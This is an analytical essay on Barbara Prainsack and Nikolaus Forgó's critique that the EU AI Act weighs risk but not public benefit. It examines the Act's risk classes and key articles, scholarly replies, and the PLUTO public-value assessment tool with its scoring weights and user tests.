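# Barbara Prainsack's critique of the EU AI Act's risk-based approach

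## How does the EU AI Act regulate by risk?

In March 2024, the political scientist Barbara Prainsack and the legal scholar Nikolaus Forgó, both at the University of Vienna, published *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk without assessing public benefit*, a three-page commentary in *Nature Medicine*. In the abstract, they object that the European Union's AI Act "focuses on risk without considering benefits".

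The Act is an EU regulation, so it directly binds companies and authorities in every member state. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, according to the chronology in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. Prainsack and Forgó were therefore writing about a text that had political agreement but was not yet law. The Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU and organisations that use them there, but not military systems or those used only for scientific research.

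The EU AI Act takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for systems that could do more harm. Recital 26, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's binding articles, ties the rules to "the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems can generate". Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, in the marked-up text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under this engineering definition, a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can count as equal risks. The definition also leaves out what anyone gains by taking the risk.

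Lawmakers made most of the risk estimates in advance by sorting uses of AI into classes, instead of requiring a new estimate for every system. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), writing shortly before the Act's adoption, complained that it sorts uses broadly by area of application and lacks a clear method for assessing risk in a concrete situation.

### The four classes

The Act bans practices in its highest risk category, unacceptable risk. The European Commission counts nine such practices, including the use of AI to recognise employees' emotions at work. A company cannot make a banned system lawful by documenting or testing it carefully. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026.

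According to the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator RTR, high-risk AI systems are legal only if they meet a set of requirements. For example, the maker of software that sorts CVs for an employer must manage the software's risks, document how it works and check that it complies with the law before selling it. The employer must then have a person oversee it. Most of the Act's detailed duties concern high-risk systems. These duties do not apply yet, because lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

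Limited risk, which the Commission now calls transparency risk, mainly concerns deception. People talking to a chatbot should know that it is a machine. Providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as AI-generated, and deepfakes need a visible label. This category carries no duties beyond this kind of disclosure.

All other AI systems are of minimal risk. These include spam filters and, according to the Commission, the vast majority of AI now used in the EU. The Act adds no rules for these systems, although data protection and consumer law still apply to them. Recital 26 lists bans, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency duties, but does not mention a minimal-risk class.

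The Act classifies an AI system by its intended purpose rather than its technology. A program that scores short texts is high-risk if it is meant to mark school exams, but the Act adds almost no requirements if it is meant to rate film reviews. The intended purpose is determined from the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the classification depends a good deal on how a company describes its product.

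General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules outside the four risk classes. Their providers have had transparency and copyright duties since August 2025. Providers of models that could pose systemic risks must also assess and mitigate those risks.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6 of the Act, a system can become high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses.

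The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates. Annex I lists the relevant laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI must be the product itself or one of its safety components, meaning a part that prevents danger or whose failure creates it. The existing law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift would not qualify, because the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, excludes components that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger someone. In a few sectors, including civil aviation, most of the Act's articles do not apply directly, and equivalent requirements are to be added to the sector's own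 law.

On this route, an AI system's risk class largely depends on the product it is part of. For example, the lawmakers who wrote the law on lifts decided which lifts need an outside check, and they were thinking about cables and doors rather than AI.

A system can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in *Annex III*, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Most of these uses are listed for reasons other than physical danger. Software that decides on university admissions, for example, is unlikely to injure anyone. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, it is listed because it can determine the course of a person's education and career, and therefore their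 ability to earn a living, and because a badly designed system may discriminate. In *Essential Services*, the Commission gives a similar reason for listing software that authorities use to grant or refuse public benefits.

A use on the list is not always high-risk. Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision, provided that it fits one of four descriptions:

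- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a human has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that files job applications by date would presumably qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks the applicants would not. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and must record its reasoning and register the system. An authority can later ask to see the record. The Commission was required to give companies guidelines with worked examples by 2 February 2026, but its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still open for public comment that July.

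### What a provider must do before sale

The Act calls a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name a provider, and an organisation that uses the system a deployer. Suppose a provider wants to sell CV-sorting software to employers. Its training data must be good enough to minimise discriminatory results. The software must be accurate, robust and secure, and it must log its activity so that someone can later trace a result. Employers must get clear instructions and a way to oversee the software. The provider must run a quality management system, which amounts to written procedures for doing all this reliably. It must also write the technical documentation before the sale, as Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *High-risk AI systems*, because that file is the evidence that the product complies.

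Risk management is central to these duties. Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's current text, it continues throughout the system's life. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the software as intended. It then estimates how serious those risks are, along with the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting people by score without anyone reading their applications. Later it adds any risks that appear in data from actual use.

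The provider must then take measures against those risks. If the software ranks women below equally qualified men, the provider might retrain it on different data, add a warning for when the rankings diverge, and tell employers which jobs the scores are least reliable for. According to the German engineering association VDE, a technical standard, EN 18228, puts such measures in order, with safe design first and information for users last. The provider must also test the software before sale, against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance, and consider whether the software is likely to harm minors or other vulnerable groups.

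Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. If hundreds of employers buy the same software and the same applicants fail everywhere, the harm comes from the product's market share as much as from its design, so it is unclear whether the provider has to count it among these risks.

The risk that remains after these steps is called the residual risk. Article 9 requires it to be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but does not define that phrase. According to VDE, the provider may not put the system on the market if the residual risk is not acceptable.

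The last large step is the conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. Under *Article 43*, who performs it depends on how the system became high-risk. On the product route, the provider follows the procedure in the existing product law, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. This often involves a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. For biometric systems, the provider may do the assessment itself only if it has fully followed recognised technical standards or specifications, and otherwise needs a notified body. For the other seven areas of Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself.

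CV-sorting software falls under one of those seven, so the company that built it also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. No outsider has to confirm that judgment before the first employer buys a licence. Article 16 requires the company to sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE marking and complete the required registration. After that, the company must monitor the software in use and report serious incidents. Authorities can carry out inspections and impose fines, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

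### Product safety and fundamental rights

The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product laws since 2008. Under this template, legislators write general requirements, standards bodies supply the technical detail, manufacturers demonstrate compliance before sale, and national authorities monitor the market afterwards. RTR notes that the laws in the main part of Annex I also rest on this template. The Act uses the same terms, such as "notified bodies" and "harmonised standards", and the CE marking found on toys and phone chargers also appears on hiring software.

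The template works well for hazards that one can count. An engineer can load a lift cable until it breaks, and accident records show how often cables break in service. The AI Act applies the same procedure to fundamental rights, among which its first article includes democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The probability and severity of harm to these rights are much harder to state. A test can show that software shortlists fewer women than men, but not, by itself, whether the difference is unjust or how many wrongly rejected applicants amount to a severe harm. The applicants may never learn that software was involved in the decision. The Commission concedes some of this in its case for the law, where it says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it is difficult to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. The Act requires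 some deployers, as well as providers, to assess these risks, through a fundamental rights impact assessment of their own.

The AI Act also follows product safety law in mostly leaving buyers to judge whether a product is useful. An inspector who certifies a toy need not know whether children will enjoy it. (Medical devices are an exception, because EU law requires a judgment about their benefit.) The institutions behind the Act did have benefits in mind. The European Parliament's *EU AI Act* mentions better healthcare, cleaner transport and cheaper energy, and the Act's stated purposes include the uptake of trustworthy AI and support for innovation. But these are hopes for AI in general. The provider of a particular system must declare its purpose and show that it performs consistently for that purpose, which is different from showing that it does good. CV-sorting software performs well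 if it ranks applicants as its maker intended, even if employers don't get better staff and applicants don't get a fairer hearing.

At the end of the Article 9 procedure, the provider only has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not have to assess what good the system does, or for whom.

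## What do Prainsack and Forgó say the Act leaves out?

In the abstract of *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, Prainsack and Forgó warn that the Act's focus on risk alone "could hinder the development of new technology while failing to protect the public". Only subscribers can read the full commentary, but both authors have explained their views in interviews.

That warning combines two complaints that usually come from opposing groups, companies that find a law too strict and campaigners who find it too lax. Two hypothetical systems show how one law could be both.

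Suppose a small company sells software that ranks emergency calls for a city's fire brigade. Each year the software gets fire engines to 500 fires sooner and wrongly delays them on the way to 10 others. Ranking emergency calls is on the Act's high-risk list, so the company must manage the danger to those 10 callers, document its work and assess its own compliance. It gets no credit for the 500 fires reached sooner. If compliance costs more than the few interested cities will pay, the company may give up, and those 500 callers a year will wait longer again. A web shop that uses AI to put the phone cases with the highest profit margin at the top of the page has no added duties under the Act, because this hurts nobody, even though it helps only the shop's owner.

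The fire brigade's software shows how the Act could hinder technology. It shows less clearly how the Act could fail to protect the public, since nobody needs protection from a harmless program. But the public loses something when useful software never arrives, and it may give up small amounts of personal data or electricity for systems that bring it no benefit. A law that covers only serious harm would address neither loss. The warning is still a prediction, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

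### What each author wants

In *We should not be afraid of AI*, an interview in the University of Vienna's magazine Rudolphina, Forgó said that the Act's risk classes rest on assumptions about the future and on ethical beliefs that have not always been broadly debated. His example was live video surveillance, in which AI identifies people as they pass a camera. Lawmakers clearly opposed it at first, but after a very long debate they allowed it under certain conditions, for instance in connection with serious crimes. Forgó paraphrased the resulting text as "We do not want this in Europe, unless we need it". He saw good arguments on both sides, but it bothered him that the discussion had reached only a few experts.

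That description is a little harsh, since the Commission held a public consultation before proposing the Act, and newspapers covered the fight over facial recognition. It seems fairer for less publicized choices, such as which uses belong on the high-risk list.

Forgó also complained that the Act doesn't adequately address how it fits with other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. People who are harmed by an AI system, or who want to use one, may not know which authority is responsible. This complaint is about clarity rather than benefits, but unclear rules could produce both of the failings described in the paper's abstract, because a small company has to spend money on lawyers and an injured person has no obvious place to go.

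Forgó told Rudolphina that lawmakers could have thought much more about how AI might serve the common good and not only major companies. He hoped, for instance, that it could give patients more say in medical decisions. He worried that universities can no longer keep up with private AI research, and wanted rules to ensure that this research benefits more than the companies' shareholders. But he also wanted to remove the obstacles that keep European research from reaching the market, which is closer to what a company would ask for.

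Prainsack emphasized a different problem when she spoke to the journalist Pfeffer (2024) in *I am not idealizing solidarity*, the same month the commentary appeared. She said the European regulator is stuck in the framework of fair-market competition. This framework tries to make companies compete on equal terms and assumes they will own the technology. Meanwhile, public bodies increasingly rely on technology from a few near-monopolies to carry out public functions, and so lose both expertise and democratic control. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission and which Prainsack chaired, had made the same point in a statement the year before.

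If large language models are critical infrastructure, Prainsack told Pfeffer, it is astounding how little public money goes into them. She wanted states to invest in research, technology and education, and then to keep the results in public ownership under democratic control instead of passing them on to large corporations. Regulation that draws red lines was, in her view, only part of the job. (She also described data solidarity, her approach to sharing the benefits and risks of data use more fairly.)

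Prainsack and Forgó both want AI to serve more people than just the owners of large companies. In the fire brigade's case, Forgó might ask whether the city knows which authority to call and whether the law encourages anyone to build such software. Prainsack might ask who owns the software and what the brigade will do if the owner doubles the price. Lawmakers could address much of Forgó's complaint by amending the Act, but addressing Prainsack's would take budgets and public institutions, which a product safety law cannot supply. Public ownership would not ensure that people benefit either, since a city can pay for software that turns out to be useless.

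### Where the Act mentions benefits

Taken literally, the abstract's statement that the Act does not consider benefits is too strong. Recital 4 lists many fields in which AI can do good, including healthcare, farming, education and energy, and adds that AI can give companies a competitive advantage. But recitals are not binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy*, argue that EU lawmakers assume innovation will benefit society and use that assumption to justify the risks. The critique therefore depends on distinguishing benefits that lawmakers assume from benefits that someone tests case by case.

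Article 7, which governs changes to the high-risk list, comes closer to a test. Before adding a use, the Commission must consider "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit" for individuals, groups or society, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*. The phrase is oddly placed among criteria for judging how large a risk is. Ranking emergency calls does not become less dangerous by being useful, so the Commission would have to decide how the estimated benefit should affect its decision. It would also be judging a whole type of use, not one company's product. The lawmakers who wrote the original list did not have to follow Article 7.

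Article 46 lets a national authority permit the use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security, the protection of life and health, or environmental protection. A fire brigade could perhaps get its software early this way during a summer of forest fires. The permission is temporary, and the authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, however large the public benefit.

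Article 59 is the closest the Act comes to a case-by-case test of public benefit. It applies in regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where developers can build and test AI before they sell it. A developer there may reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for a system that safeguards a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as public health, the environment or the quality of public services. The fire brigade's supplier might pass, but the phone-case shop would not. However, the test covers only access to data during development and is based on the developer's aim. Article 59 does not require anyone to check later whether the finished system did any good.

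### Does the Act already balance harm against purpose?

One reply to Prainsack and Forgó is that lawmakers took benefits into account when they sorted systems into classes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, make the fullest case for this. They start from the Act's definition of risk. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results:

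expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a harmful event, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. If lawmakers had relied on this sum alone, they would have put any two systems with the same expected harm in the same class, regardless of their benefits.

But the Act's classes work differently. The Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions, but permits it for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues consider the intrusion excessive in both cases, and conclude that the legitimate purpose moves the system from the banned class to the high-risk one. In their account, lawmakers classify a system in two steps. They first weigh the possible harm to people's rights against the system's purpose, which gives the risk it would pose without regulation. They then weigh how far regulation would reduce that risk against the burden on companies, users and authorities, and choose the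 lightest class that keeps the result acceptable. Even the minimal-risk class fits this account, since the burden of regulating spam filters would outweigh the benefit.

Forgó's own example supports the reply. Lawmakers made exceptions to the ban on live video surveillance because they thought some purposes, such as finding missing people, could justify the intrusion. This was a judgment about benefits, even if few people took part in it.

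The emotion recognition example is less conclusive than it looks. An employer who uses such a system for safety is presumably less likely to punish people for looking bored, so the exception may reflect a smaller harm as well as a better purpose. A legitimate purpose also need not benefit the public. Gasiola and colleagues count the freedom to conduct a business among the provider's interests when they balance interests. The phone-case shop has that freedom too, so this kind of balancing can give weight to a purpose that benefits only the seller.

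The larger problem for the reply is that lawmakers weighed benefits against risks in advance, for whole categories of systems. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* similarly describes high-risk systems as a category whose benefits are thought to outweigh its risks if proper controls are in place. But one company's emergency software might save many lives while another's might do no better than the brigade's experienced dispatchers, and both would be in the same class with the same duties. Outsiders also cannot easily check the assumption that the benefits outweigh the risks, because neither the Commission's impact assessment nor its later guidelines set out a specific method for calculating risk, as Gasiola and colleagues note.

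But there is good reason to be wary of giving benefits more weight. Suppose the 10 delayed callers all have foreign accents, which the software handles badly. Most people would not think 500 faster arrivals made this fair. Gasiola and colleagues argue that when a system interferes with the core of a fundamental right, the harm always outweighs the purpose. Any proposal to make the Act weigh benefits needs a limit like this, because otherwise a large enough gain for the majority could excuse almost anything done to a few people.

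### Can a benefit make a risk acceptable?

The question of benefit comes up again in Article 9, which requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable. In ordinary life, whether a risk is acceptable depends on what one gets for it. People accept the risk of driving, for example, because they want to get somewhere. Teichmann reads the Act in roughly this way, as tolerating some remaining risk given the system's usefulness. The Act's stated aim of supporting innovation also favours this reading.

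Deciding whether to add a safety measure is different from deciding whether the whole system is worth the risk that remains. Suppose a change to the fire brigade's software would cut the wrongful delays from 10 to 8, but would slow the rankings so much that engines reached only 300 fires sooner instead of 500. A provider who rejects the change for that reason is counting a benefit, but only the part that the change would remove. The provider still has not asked whether 500 faster arrivals justify 10 delays.

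The Act's wording gives little support for the second calculation. In the European Commission's text of the Act, Article 9 mentions an "appropriate balance", but this refers to how a provider carries out the Act's various requirements together. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, compared the Commission's draft with EU medical device law and found that it borrowed much of the wording on risk but left out the reference to a benefit-risk ratio. They could not tell why, but inferred that the Commission wanted a narrow reading. That draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The final article is milder and asks for reduction through design as far as is technically feasible. Lawmakers did not add the ratio when they softened the wording, although Article 7 suggests that they could write about benefits when they wanted to.

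Article 9 therefore probably allows a provider to consider benefits, but clearly does not require it. Permission alone would not satisfy Prainsack and Forgó. The company that built the emergency software judges the software's remaining risk itself, and could choose which benefits to mention. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever calculation gives the lowest risk. For example, it might collect very little data and then report that it had observed no harm. The company could just as easily exaggerate the software's benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted regulators and affected people to have a say in which risks are acceptable, because the judgment depends on values as well as measurements.

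Another opportunity to ask about benefits comes when an organisation starts to use a system. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use most systems on the high-risk list. The fire brigade would have to do one. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, it must cover:

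- the process in which the brigade will use the software;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the software is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people;
- how humans will oversee the software;
- what the brigade will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The list does not require the brigade to say how callers benefit. The brigade could mention faster arrivals when it describes its process, but the assessment would be complete without them. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU left the list unchanged and only made it easier for organisations to reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment. That older assessment covers whether the use of personal data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, so reusing it may bring in some consideration of the purpose.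 But this requirement is still about data, and a brigade could meet it well without knowing whether its software helped to put out fires.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* presents Article 27 as a minimum standard, which national authorities may exceed by scrutinizing fundamental rights more rigorously. It is unclear whether they could also ask about public benefit, since that question goes beyond rights.

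### Who gains?

Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, reaches much the same conclusion as Prainsack and Forgó. He finds that the Act lacks a mechanism for assessing benefits to society alongside risks, and sees the same slant in the impact assessment that the Commission published with its proposal in 2021. The Commission listed six problems for the law to solve. By Fourie's count, two concerned the risks of AI, and three concerned compliance, legal uncertainty and fragmented rules. The sixth concerned benefits that society might miss, but the Commission framed it narrowly, as a matter of the EU's global competitiveness. Counting problems is a crude measure, since one could matter more than the other five. The framing is better evidence of the slant, because AI could make Europe more competitive without doing much for society.

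Fourie supports regulation by risk and cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers in favour of keeping and even deepening it. One can defend the approach and still think the Act departs from it. People take risks to gain something, so a regulator judging which risks are worth taking has to consider the gain too.

A defender of the Act could answer that other laws and budgets are meant to promote useful technology. Fourie himself points to the European Chips Act as a more enabling approach. This division of labour is reasonable if someone checks whether the promotion helps the public, but Wachter and colleagues doubt that anyone does. They reviewed 13 EU laws and proposals on technology and found that these mostly limit risks and rarely oblige anyone to do good. The AI Act, for instance, does not require any company to improve education or job satisfaction with AI. A law could therefore reduce risk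 and leave the public no better off, because, as they put it, "less risky technologies are not necessarily socially beneficial".

They also argue that the public is already paying. The EU's InvestAI initiative aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including €50 billion from taxes, and companies also benefit from tax breaks and easier access to land, electricity and data. Wachter and colleagues looked at what companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia promise in return. In a sample of reports and sales material, they found plenty about growth and productivity but little detail about benefits to the general public. This is weak evidence about who gains, because sales material is written for customers. They also define subsidies very broadly, to include lax enforcement of the law. Their examples from Romania and North Holland are more persuasive, because local authorities there gave data centre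 companies financial and environmental incentives and very few of the promised jobs appeared.

Wachter and colleagues would require AI companies that seek subsidies to predict measurable benefits to people's happiness, and would hold them to those predictions. The test would apply when a company gets public money, whereas the AI Act applies at the point of sale. The phone-case shop could keep ranking phone cases without justifying itself, but if its owner wanted public money to build a data centre, he would have to say how the public would benefit.

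## How would public value be assessed?

Prainsack would ask about benefits whenever anyone uses data, whereas Wachter and colleagues would ask only when an AI company wants public money. Her research group in Vienna has built a free online questionnaire for this, the Public Value Assessment Tool, or PLUTO. The group made it for data use in general, not for the AI Act, but it shows in some detail what Prainsack would consider besides risk.

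### Data solidarity

PLUTO puts data solidarity, Prainsack's approach to sharing benefits and risks, into practice. Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues (2022), in *Data Solidarity*, a white paper that Forgó co-wrote, describe three pillars:

- **Support valuable uses.** Public authorities should fund data uses that are likely to create significant public value, or ease the rules for them.
- **Prevent and mitigate harm.** Lawmakers should ban dangerous uses, and people who come to harm anyway should get help, even if nobody broke the law and they cannot prove who caused the harm.
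- **Share commercial profits.** Companies should return some of what they earn from data to the public, whose data and infrastructure made the profit possible.

In ICT&health's *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* (2025), Prainsack suggested that companies could pay licence fees or levies into a national or EU fund for public health.

All this assumes that risk depends on how people use data, not on its type. Data protection law gives extra protection to types it considers sensitive, such as health records. But suppose a bank learns from one data set that people who buy sports goods online default on their mortgages more often. It could then turn down other people who buy running shoes, including some whose data it never studied. By contrast, a hospital that reuses old urine samples, with the names removed, for disease research may do a lot of good at little risk.

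The premise is somewhat overstated, since stolen psychiatric records can hurt patients whatever the clinic was using them for. But the AI Act already reflects much of the premise, because it classifies systems by their intended purpose.

### Public value and public interest

In the white paper, data use creates public value if it will plausibly have clear benefits for many people, for society as a whole or for future generations, and if no person or group is likely to experience significant and undue harm. Koesten, Gyarmati and colleagues (2025), in *PLUTO*, a paper that Prainsack also co-wrote, give five conditions:

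1. The data use contributes to goals that society widely agrees on.
2. No person or group is likely to risk significant and undue harm.
3. There are sufficient procedures for mitigating harm.
4. The process is transparent to the public.
5. The main motive is to benefit society or a part of it.

Public value is higher if the benefits reach disadvantaged groups, last into the future or narrow the gap in power between ordinary people and large digital companies.

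The fifth condition is hard to defend if taken literally. A company that sells a cheap and accurate cancer test mainly to make money would fail it, even though the motive leaves patients no worse off. PLUTO itself is milder because it gives a commercial motive zero points instead of a penalty.

EU law more often uses the older idea of public interest, as in the AI Act's rule on reusing personal data in regulatory sandboxes. Prainsack told Pfeffer that economically powerful players keep arguing successfully that everything they do is in the public interest. If an activity either is or isn't in the public interest, a company whose app helps a few patients can claim to meet the test as easily as a hospital can. Public value is a matter of degree, so the company would have to say how much good the app does, for whom and at what risk.

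### Four types of data use

Prainsack and colleagues sort data uses into four types by their benefits and risks, and each type has its own policy. The examples come from their white paper.

| Type | Public benefit | Risk | Policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | Support it with public money or lighter rules | A public health body studies supermarket sales to improve school meals |
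| B | Low | Low | Allow it, but return some of the profit to the public | A clothing company tailors advertisements to its customers' tastes |
| C | High | High | Allow it only if the data user can reduce the risk to an acceptable level | An NGO studies former members of organised crime to make financial crime easier to report |
| D | Low | High | Ban it, with fines large enough to deter powerful companies | A social media company looks for ways to make people who post hateful content more active |

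(The white paper has a Type C use turning into Type B once its risks are low enough. By the definitions in the table, it would become Type A.)

The shop that uses AI to promote its most profitable phone cases is clearly Type B. The AI Act adds no duties for it, whereas under data solidarity it could carry on but would have to give up a share of the profit. The software that ranks emergency calls is Type A if wrongly delaying 10 callers a year is an acceptable risk, but probably Type C if those callers all have foreign accents. As Type A, it could get public money, which might keep its small supplier in business.

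Lighter rules for Type A are more doubtful. Someone has to predict that a system is low-risk before the lighter rules apply, and the rules it is then exempt from may be the ones that would have shown that the prediction was wrong.

### How PLUTO calculates a score

A user of PLUTO first states whether they are assessing their own use of data or someone else's. PLUTO has 25 questions in four groups: the data user (the person or organisation that uses the data), the benefits, the risks, and the institutional safeguards, such as complaints procedures. Almost every answer carries a weight, a number of points that goes into either a risk score or a benefit score. The University of Vienna publishes the weights with a reason for each. At present, 15 questions affect the risk score and nine the benefit score.

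Question 8, for example, is about whether the data user has a procedure for responding to public requests for information. Koesten and colleagues print a weight of +2 for having a procedure and -2 for having none. The website now has these weights the other way round, which makes more sense because a lower risk score is better. An answer in the user's own words counts as 0, since the software can't evaluate it, and "I don't know" is left out of the calculation.

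PLUTO then adds up the points and rescales each total to a range from -1 to 1:

rescaled score = 2(s − min)/(max − min) − 1

Here s is the raw score, and min and max are the lowest and highest possible scores. As an invented example, suppose a project gets 14 points for benefit on a scale from -10 to 22. That is 24 points above the minimum on a 32-point scale, so the rescaled score is 2 × 24/32 − 1 = 0.5.

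The two rescaled scores place the project on a chart with four quadrants, one for each type. The results page also lists recommended improvements. For instance, a data user without a procedure for Question 8 learns that responding better to information requests would lower the risk.

The boundaries between the quadrants appear to be at zero, the middle of the scale, which is a raw score of 6 in the invented example. In the theory, Types C and D pose unacceptably high risks, but a project can cross the middle of the scale without anyone having decided that its risks are unacceptable.

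### What the weights reward

The benefit score depends little on what the data use achieves. Five of the nine questions behind it are about the data user: what kind of organisation it is, what it mainly does, how large it is, where its money comes from and how openly it reports on its work. One is about motive, and the other three are about whether the benefits will reach low- and middle-income countries, marginalised groups and future generations. Judging by the published explanations, none of the nine is about how many people benefit or whether the product works.

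The emergency-call software would therefore get the same benefit score whether it got fire engines to 5 fires sooner or to 5,000. A European city would lose two points because its software is unlikely to help people in poorer countries. These choices suit a questionnaire that any citizen can fill in, since a patient deciding whether to share data can find out who runs a company more easily than how well its product works. But anyone who wants to know whether an AI system's benefits justify its risks needs to know how large those benefits are.

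Another problem is that a company could cancel out a risk of discrimination in the risk score by, say, running its servers on renewable energy. An elevated risk to groups protected by anti-discrimination law adds five points, and extensive measures to limit environmental damage subtract five. The second condition for public value, that no group suffers significant and undue harm, is meant to rule this out. But a sum of points cannot enforce that condition unless some answers alone are enough to fail a project.

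Experts chose the weights, so the score also reflects their politics. El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack (2025), in *Data solidarity*, accept that people may disagree about what public value means and that numbers lose some of the detail. They reply that PLUTO is a prototype whose questions and weights other organisations can change, and that a structured assessment is more consistent than qualitative judgment alone. The second reply is stronger, because two officials who disagree about a project can at least find the answer or weight they disagree on. But scores become less comparable the more freely organisations change the weights.

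### Testing PLUTO

In 2023 the Vienna group invited 42 experts to try PLUTO, and 16 gave feedback, most of them academics. Some could not tell how the weights worked, so the group published them. The experts also noticed that results clustered in Type C. The group found that too many questions raised both scores, so even people who deliberately tried to get another type got Type C. Koesten and colleagues report that rescaling the scores solved this.

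Rescaling may have fixed the arithmetic, but an even spread of results is not evidence that they are correct, because nobody knows how many real projects belong in each quadrant. El-Sayed and colleagues also tried PLUTO on real cases and adjusted the weights so that the scores agreed with qualitative assessments of benefit and risk. The adjusted scores reflect the assessors' opinions more closely, but this can't show that those opinions are right.

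In October 2023, 24 experts in data ethics, data science and law went through the questionnaire at a workshop in Berlin. Some found it biased towards users in rich countries. The group changed a question about a data user's record of helping people in poorer countries to one about whether such help is plausible.

The group later tested PLUTO on 12 non-specialists, who thought aloud during video calls of about an hour as they used it to assess a fictional company, Diagnosys AI. The company wants to use X-ray and CT scans from a public hospital network to improve the diagnostic software it sells. The scans carry no names, but someone could perhaps link them back to patients. The benefits go mainly to the company and the healthcare providers that buy its software, though patients might also gain. Only rich countries are likely to benefit. The software has been slightly less accurate for some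 demographic groups, and it could misdiagnose people or widen existing health disparities. Diagnosys AI assesses risks only ad hoc, has no process for monitoring wider harm, and could not stop the software across the network at once. Patients have to complain through the hospital.

Koesten and colleagues wrote the scenario as a Type D case, with high risk and low benefit, which means a ban under data solidarity. But their description omits how many illnesses the software would detect that doctors now miss. If it found hundreds of early cancers a year, many people would call the case Type C and would want the company to repair its safeguards rather than abandon the software.

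Participants gave PLUTO a mean score of 91.67 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire. This excellent result shows that PLUTO is easy to use, but not that its verdicts are right. Testing the verdicts would require real projects whose effects are already known. Several participants also assumed at first that "benefit" meant the company's commercial gain, a mistake that could distort many of the answers.

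One participant liked not having to make any ethical judgments, because "the tool basically does the ethical judgment". Koesten and colleagues present this as a sign that PLUTO makes people feel capable of assessing data use. It is also concerning, because the participant had in effect adopted the judgments of whoever set the weights. Another participant had thought the value of Diagnosys AI quite high, but came to agree with the tool's lower rating after seeing it. El-Sayed, Prainsack and colleagues (2023), who made the tool, describe it in *PLUTO* as work in progress that should not be the sole basis for any decision.

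### Gaming and marketing

Experts at the Berlin workshop worried that people could game PLUTO, since anyone can look up which answers earn the best score. People may be able to game it even without looking up how answers are weighted. One of the 12 non-specialists guessed that Diagnosys AI would have got a higher benefit score if its research had counted as scientific instead of industrial.

The group kept the weights public for openness and added a note asking users to answer in good faith. Koesten and colleagues argue that PLUTO doesn't need to be "gaming-proof" because it is a self-assessment with no consequences. That argument is fair for a charity that wants to improve its own work. But Prainsack told Pfeffer that moving from public interest to public value makes the system harder to game, which seems true only if someone other than the company checks the answers.

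A good score could also have commercial value without any legal effect. One participant would expect a company that wanted their data to show them a completed PLUTO questionnaire. A company might do so willingly, and print its Type A result on the packaging. *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger 2024) discusses a similar risk, that "public interest AI" becomes a mere marketing label. Klinger, a political scientist, said that presenting AI as good is an important part of selling it, and that companies have hardly any incentive to build AI for the public interest. Hacker, a legal scholar, called the risk of "ethics washing" quite serious.

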